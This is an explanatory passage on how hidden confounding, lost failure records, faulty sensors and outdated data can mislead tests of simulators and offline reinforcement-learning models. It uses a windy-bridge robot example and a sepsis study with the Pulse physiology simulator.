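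Experience with one danger did not always carry over to another. Models trained without any of the failures caused by tilting the wrist did slightly better than the released model on one group of these failures and worse on another. A log full of dropped cups may therefore not help with tilted ones, and is even less likely to help with a wet bridge. To record the missing failures, someone has to carry out the dangerous actions. This does little harm in a simulator or with a plastic cup, but on the bridge every recorded slip carries a penalty of 100.

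## Logs with unrecorded causes or missing records

A tester can misjudge the bridge even from a log with hundreds of crossings. Suppose the slip probability is 0.02 on calm days and 0.50 on windy days, and 80 per cent of days are calm. The drivers cross on every calm day and take the long way on every windy day. They can feel the wind, but nobody records it, and the robot has no wind sensor.

About 2 per cent of the logged crossings end in a slip. A robot that crosses every day slips with probability

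$$0.80\times 0.02+0.20\times 0.50=0.116.$$

The log gives an estimated value of 7.8 per trip for crossing every day, but the true value is about −2.8. The estimate is wrong because of *hidden confounding*: the wind, which the log doesn't record, influenced both the drivers' choice and the outcome.

The bet against the robot's set of slip probabilities, 0.10 to 0.30, succeeds after about 58 crossings, as it did on the original bridge. But here the rejection is a mistake, because the correct value, 0.116, is in the set. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms no longer holds, because the logged outcomes come only from calm days. If the tester replaces the set with the logged 0.02, the robot starts crossing and loses almost 8 per trip compared with the long way.

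Other checks on the log don't reveal the problem. Every logged crossing has the same slip probability whatever happened before it, so the recorded state appears to be complete. Coverage looks excellent, with a density ratio of 1.25 for the policy that always crosses. Importance weights don't help, because weights based on the recorded state are the same for every crossing, so the weighted slip rate is still 0.02. The log contains no crossings from windy days, but a tester without wind readings cannot see this.

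*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a simpler example. A demonstrator sees a coin toss that the log omits, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 always fails. In the other, the attempt succeeds exactly when the coin lands heads, whatever the action. Both environments produce the same log, half of it successes with action 1 and half failures with action 0. But an agent that always takes action 1 succeeds every time in the first environment and half the time in the second. Although the log contains plenty of both actions, collecting more data from this demonstrator would never distinguish the two environments.

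Hidden confounding can arise whenever the demonstrator perceives more than the log records. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) point out that unrecorded weather or road conditions may affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) created the problem in 12 Atari games by hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Boxing, the hidden part was the right half of the ring, where one strong demonstrator preferred to fight. A technician who steers the robot using only its recorded camera images has fewer chances to use unrecorded cues than one who stands beside the bridge.

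### What a confounded log can still refute

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2026) studies how to test a simulator with logs like these. It calls a simulator *interventionally correct* if, for every starting observation and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as those the real process would produce if someone imposed those actions. On the windy bridge, a correct simulator without a wind variable produces slips in 11.6 per cent of crossings, so one that produces slips in 2 per cent is wrong even though it matches the log perfectly.

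We cannot show from a log that a simulator is correct in this sense without further assumptions. Each day has one outcome if the drivers cross and another if they take the long way, and the log contains only the one that happened. Suppose we keep every recorded outcome but change what crossing would have led to on the days when the drivers took the long way. The log stays the same, but the probability of a slip if the drivers crossed every day changes. The same argument applies to any sequence of actions that the logging policy does not always follow, however long the log is.

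The usual extra assumption is that each logged action depended only on recorded information and independent chance. A randomised experiment ensures this. The assumption also holds if the recorded state and action fully determine the next state, since a hidden cause then has no further effect on it. Full determination may be a reasonable assumption for some low-level engineering problems, but not for a bridge where the same crossing sometimes ends in a slip.

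Refuting a simulator takes less. Cornish and colleagues look for statements that must be true if the simulator is correct, and then test whether the log contradicts them. They derive these statements from worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. For the windy bridge, the lower bound assumes that crossing would have been safe on every day the drivers took the long way, and the upper bound assumes that it would have ended in a slip on all of those days. If $p$ is the slip probability for crossing every day,

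$$0.80\times0.02=0.016\;\le\;p\;\le\;0.016+0.20=0.216.$$

These bounds hold whatever the hidden cause is. They overlap the robot's set, so the tester is right not to reject that set, but they exclude the models with a slip probability above 0.216. Excluding those models raises the worst-case value of crossing from −23 to about −13.8, and the robot still takes the long way. Refuting a slip probability of 0.30 takes about 260 logged days with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives exact but conservative confidence limits.

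The bounds also fail to rule out the optimistic set, 0.01 to 0.03, even though that set is wrong here. A direct comparison with the log would be worse, because it would make the set look accurate. Cornish and colleagues give a similar example, in which drivers with old brake pads avoid braking hard and the log does not record the pads' age. A simulator that describes only cars with new pads then fits the log better than one that describes the whole fleet.

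The bounds cannot be tighter without further assumptions, because each end of the range is the true value in some possible world that would produce the same log. A tester willing to make an assumption can work out how strong it has to be. Crossing every day is better than taking the long way only if $p$ is below about 0.045, which requires a slip probability below about 0.15 on the days when the drivers stayed off the bridge. Someone who knows why they stayed off may be able to judge whether this is plausible.

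If the drivers crossed on only 2 per cent of days, and always on calm days, the bounds would be 0.0004 and 0.9804, and the log could refute almost nothing. Drivers crossed equally rarely in the original example, so the 58 crossings there refuted the robot's set only because the recorded state was complete.

A pessimistic agent can also take hidden causes into account when it plans. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) defines a *compatible world* as a model with a hidden variable that reproduces the distribution of the log. For the bridge, the windy-day slip probability could be 0 in one compatible world, 0.50 in another and 1 in a third. All three fit the log equally well, so their predictions about crossing would still differ even with unlimited data. The method trains several such worlds and lowers the estimated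 value of actions on which they disagree. Pace and colleagues report better policies on a sepsis benchmark and on health records. But the method trains only some of the possible worlds, and if wind is harmless in all of those, it won't lower the estimated value of crossing on windy days.

### Bounds over several steps

With longer sequences of actions the bounds soon become very wide, because few logged episodes follow any one sequence from start to finish. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking at subgroups that depend on what happens along the way. They compare each record with the sequence of interest up to the first action that differs, and drop the record if its observations leave the subgroup before then. If $m$ is the share of the remaining records that follow the whole sequence, the width of the bounds is

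$$(1-m)\,(y_{\text{up}}-y_{\text{lo}}),$$

where $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ are the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

Suppose one crossing in ten begins with a skid, and the drivers brake after a skid and at no other time. They cross on 80 days in 100, so they cross and then brake on 8. Without a subgroup, the bounds on the slip probability for this sequence have a width of 0.92. The subgroup of days on which a crossing would begin with a skid excludes the 72 crossings without one. That leaves the 8 days with a skid and the 20 days on which nobody crossed, so the width falls to 20/28, or about 0.71. These bounds are still wide, but they apply to the situation in which the drivers usually brake, and they limit the possible effect of hidden causes more tightly there.

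Each subgroup has to cover a range of values, such as heart rates above the median. Cornish and colleagues prove that informative bounds are in general impossible for exact values of a continuous measurement.

### A physiology simulator and 11,677 patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Hidden confounding is likely in such records because a doctor may respond to something they can omit, such as the patient's appearance, an example Pace and colleagues give.

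The researchers used 583 patients to choose hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis concerned a physiological quantity, a sequence of up to four hourly treatments and a subgroup of patients. It was either that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound or that it was not above the upper bound. The treatments were 25 combinations of fluid and drugs, as in the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues. Pulse generated 26,115 trajectories for comparison, each starting from a real patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. The researchers rejected a hypothesis only when the confidence intervals for Pulse's average and for the bound did not overlap, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

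The test rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses. The paper's text reports rejections for 10 physiological quantities, but its results table shows them for nine. Pulse's values were consistently too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. With Manski's original bounds, which do not use observations made during treatment, the test rejected 22 of 690 hypotheses.

Some of these rejections may come from wrong starting values rather than wrong treatment effects, because this version of Pulse starts eight of the nine quantities in the table at default values instead of the patient's own. A simulator with that fault is still unreliable for planning, but its developers would look for the problem in how it sets starting values, not in how it models treatment. The test rejected none of the 334 hypotheses about heart rate and breathing rate, but Pulse's predictions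 for them could still be wrong, because the bounds may have been too wide to reveal errors.

Comparing simulated and recorded averages directly would have been misleading in several cases. The paper shows two combinations of treatment and subgroup for bicarbonate in the blood. The test rejected Pulse's prediction for the first hour in the combination where its averages were closer to the recorded ones. It rejected nothing in the other combination, so hidden causes could account for the larger gap there. The paper also plots simulated and recorded glucose values for two combinations. The plots look almost alike, but the test rejected Pulse's prediction in only one of them. The gap needed to reject a simulator's prediction depends on how often the doctors gave the treatment and on how many records there are.

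### Comparing loggers

A second logger who chooses differently can reveal a hidden cause. Suppose another driver follows a fixed route that crosses the windy bridge every day. After 100 crossings each, the cautious driver has about 2 slips and the other has about 12, although the recorded state and action are the same. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Either something unrecorded affects the slips or the two drivers' robots differ.

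If both drivers stay off the bridge in wind, both logs have a slip rate of 0.02 and pass the comparison. A hundred more logs from drivers with the same habit would also pass. A tester might take this agreement as strong confirmation of 0.02, although every driver relied on the same unrecorded cue.

Statisticians call this check a second control group. Rosenbaum (1987), in *The Role of a Second Control Group in an Observational Study*, explains that its value depends on what else is known about the suspected bias, and that in the worst case it is of little use. Someone who suspects wind should therefore look for a driver who had to cross in all weathers, not just any other driver. Rosenbaum (2023), in *A second evidence factor for a second control group*, also warns that two groups may differ by too little to change the conclusion, or agree without making the evidence any stronger.

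Comparing outcomes also gives false alarms when the loggers' bridges or robots really behave differently. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) proposes a test that allows for such differences. It assumes that how people choose actions, how outcomes follow from those actions and the distribution of the hidden cause vary independently across sites. Under this assumption, if there is no hidden cause, the drivers' habits at a site give no information about how slippery its bridge is.

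Suppose a fifth of days are windy at every site, but the drivers' caution varies. Where drivers never cross in wind, they cross on 80 per cent of days and slip in 2 per cent of crossings. Where they cross on half of the windy days, they cross on 90 per cent of all days and slip in 7.3 per cent of crossings. Where they always cross, they slip in 11.6 per cent of crossings. The slip rate rises with the crossing rate, which should not happen under the independence assumption unless there is a hidden cause. Other differences between the bridges would add noise, but the pattern would still be visible with enough sites.

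Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, turn this idea into a more sensitive test. At each site, they fit one regression that predicts the action from the recorded state and another that predicts the outcome from the state and action. They then test whether the coefficients of the two regressions vary together across sites. To set the threshold, they repeatedly resample the data and shuffle how the action and outcome regressions are paired across sites.

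They prove, for a linear model with normally distributed noise, that the test can work only if the choice of actions or the distribution of the hidden cause varies between sites. Variation in the hidden cause doesn't help on the windy bridge if drivers everywhere refuse to cross in wind. The slip rate is then 0.02 at every site, whether a tenth or half of the days are windy, so the test finds nothing, even though the varying crossing rates make the data look suitable. The linear model rules this case out because it always leaves some chance variation in the action. The 2022 theorem excludes it because a perfectly consistent driver violates the theorem's assumption of *faithfulness*, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the causal structure requires it.

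The test can also report a hidden cause when there is none. If towns with slippery bridges train their drivers to be careful, habits and slipperiness vary together, and the test raises a false alarm. In simulations, it also raised too many false alarms when the regressions had the wrong form. Karlsson and Krijthe call the method "not a silver bullet". It found more of the hidden causes than competing methods did in data built from records of twin births in different American states, but the researchers had generated the treatments and outcomes themselves. In the simulations, adding sites helped more than adding records at each site, and the simple comparison of outcomes was the most sensitive method when there were few sites. A tester with two or three logs will probably have to use the simple comparison and check separately that the robots and bridges are alike.

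A tester who finds a hidden cause still needs a way to correct for it. Liao and colleagues combine several datasets with extra variables that help to separate the effect of the action from that of the hidden cause. One kind is an *instrument*, a recorded variable that influences the action and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose a dispatcher hands out urgent orders by rota, whatever the weather, and drivers with urgent orders always cross. On those days the slip rate is 0.116, the rate the robot needs. Another kind is a *proxy*, such as a wind reading from a nearby harbour, which carries information about the hidden cause. A proxy would let the tester see that the drivers avoided wind, but if nobody ever crossed in wind, the tester still could not estimate the slip rate for those conditions. Liao and colleagues then apply the usual pessimism to the remaining uncertainty.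 Their guarantees depend on assumptions about how these variables relate to the hidden cause.

### Records lost after failures

Some logs are misleading because records of the worst outcomes are missing. A robot that falls off the bridge may lose its memory card, or an engineer may delete a trip that ended early because the file looks corrupt. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.20 and nine slips in ten destroy the record. Out of 100 crossings, 80 are safe and 20 end in a slip, but the log contains only the 80 safe crossings and 2 of the slips. The slip rate in the log is therefore 2/82, or about 0.024, so the robot's optimistic set of slip probabilities, 0.01 to 0.03, passes the test.

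In general, if a share $r$ of slips survives and no safe crossing is lost, the rate in the log is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+1-p}.$$

No analysis of the surviving records can separate $r$ from $p$, but a count kept elsewhere can help. If a dispatcher's list shows that 100 crossings began, then 18 are missing, and the slip rate is between 0.02 (if all the missing crossings were safe) and 0.20 (if all of them ended in a slip). If the log keeps the first part of each trip, the tester can treat "the record ends here" as an outcome and not count trips with incomplete records as safe. A tester should therefore ask for the uncleaned log.

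Medical data raise the same difficulty. For the Pulse study, Cornish and colleagues excluded patients with any missing hourly vital signs in the first four hours, patients whose survival, fluids or drugs were not documented, and patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. A patient who died within four hours would probably lack some readings, so the results may not apply to the most severely ill. But including patients whose treatment was withdrawn can confound the results. Doctors often withdraw treatment when they expect a patient to die, and if the log omits the reason, low doses appear to cause deaths. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy learned from such records may also withdraw treatment and give unsafe advice. Excluding these patients removes that source of confounding, but it also removes evidence about what happens to people close to death.

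### Faulty sensors and mislabelled actions

If the logger's robot and the agent have the same faulty sensor, a wrong model can match the log. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.20, but the wheel sensor in both machines detects only one slip in ten. The log then shows a slip rate of 0.02, which matches the optimistic set. Repair bills or video of the bridge might reveal the fault, because neither depends on the wheel sensor.

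Adding a sensor reading to the recorded state can create confounding where there was none. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a compass reading depends on both a hidden orientation and an unrecorded wind that also affects the dynamics. Suppose the robot's heading is off by one degree half the time and, independently, wind adds one degree to the reading half the time. The driver sees the true heading, cannot feel the wind, and corrects the steering only when the heading is off. A reading of one degree then means either that the heading is off in calm air and the driver corrects it, or that the heading is right in wind and the driver does nothing. Among records with this reading, every correction happens in calm air, so if wind causes slips, correcting seems to prevent them even if it has no effect. The driver's choices are independent of the wind across all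 the records and become correlated with it only when the tester groups the records by compass reading.

Errors in the recorded actions can also make a test reject a correct model. A log may contain the speed that the driver requested when the motor delivered a different one. Suppose the slip probability is 0.02 at low speed and 0.20 at high speed, the drivers use each speed half the time, and one label in ten is wrong. The slip rate in the log is then 0.038 for records labeled low speed and 0.182 for those labeled high speed. With enough records, a test would reject a model that predicts the true probabilities.

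Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, study logs that contain only noisy stand-ins for the true actions. They use the next state as further evidence of the action, and show that this is enough to estimate a policy's value under certain assumptions. But a tester who uses the dynamics model under test to infer actions from next states will tend to overestimate the model's accuracy. It would be safer to get the true speed from a separate wheel counter, at least for a sample of trips.

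### Logs from before a change

An accurate log can also go out of date. Suppose the bridge's slip probability was 0.20 until workers resurfaced it in the spring, and has been 0.02 since. A log with 500 crossings from each period would have an overall slip rate of about 0.11. This is inside the robot's set of 0.10 to 0.30, so the pooled log appears to support a set that excludes the bridge's current slip probability. Splitting the log by date would show the change. Liao and colleagues make the same point about prices, stocks and delivery routes. Data from different periods or regions may reflect different mechanisms, and simple pooling can distort the estimated effect of an action. Their method requires the analyst to state which mechanisms may differ between sources, and it carries over only the parts that stay the same.

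A change in an unrecorded cause is harder to notice. If the share of windy days rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the slip probability for crossing every day rises from 0.116 to 0.212, but the slip rate in the cautious drivers' log stays at 0.02. Even the estimate of 0.116 from last year's randomised trial, which was correct at the time, would now be wrong.

Splitting the log by date cannot reveal a change that came after the last record. Cornish and colleagues assume that the process stays the same between testing and deployment, and warn that the results may be misleading otherwise. The robot can partly check this by comparing its own recent trips with the old log in places that both cover, such as the boardwalk. A difference there would suggest that the surface, the weather or a sensor has changed. Agreement there suggests that the sensors have not changed, but somebody would still have to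 cross the bridge again to find out whether it has changed on its own, for example because its non-slip coating has worn away.
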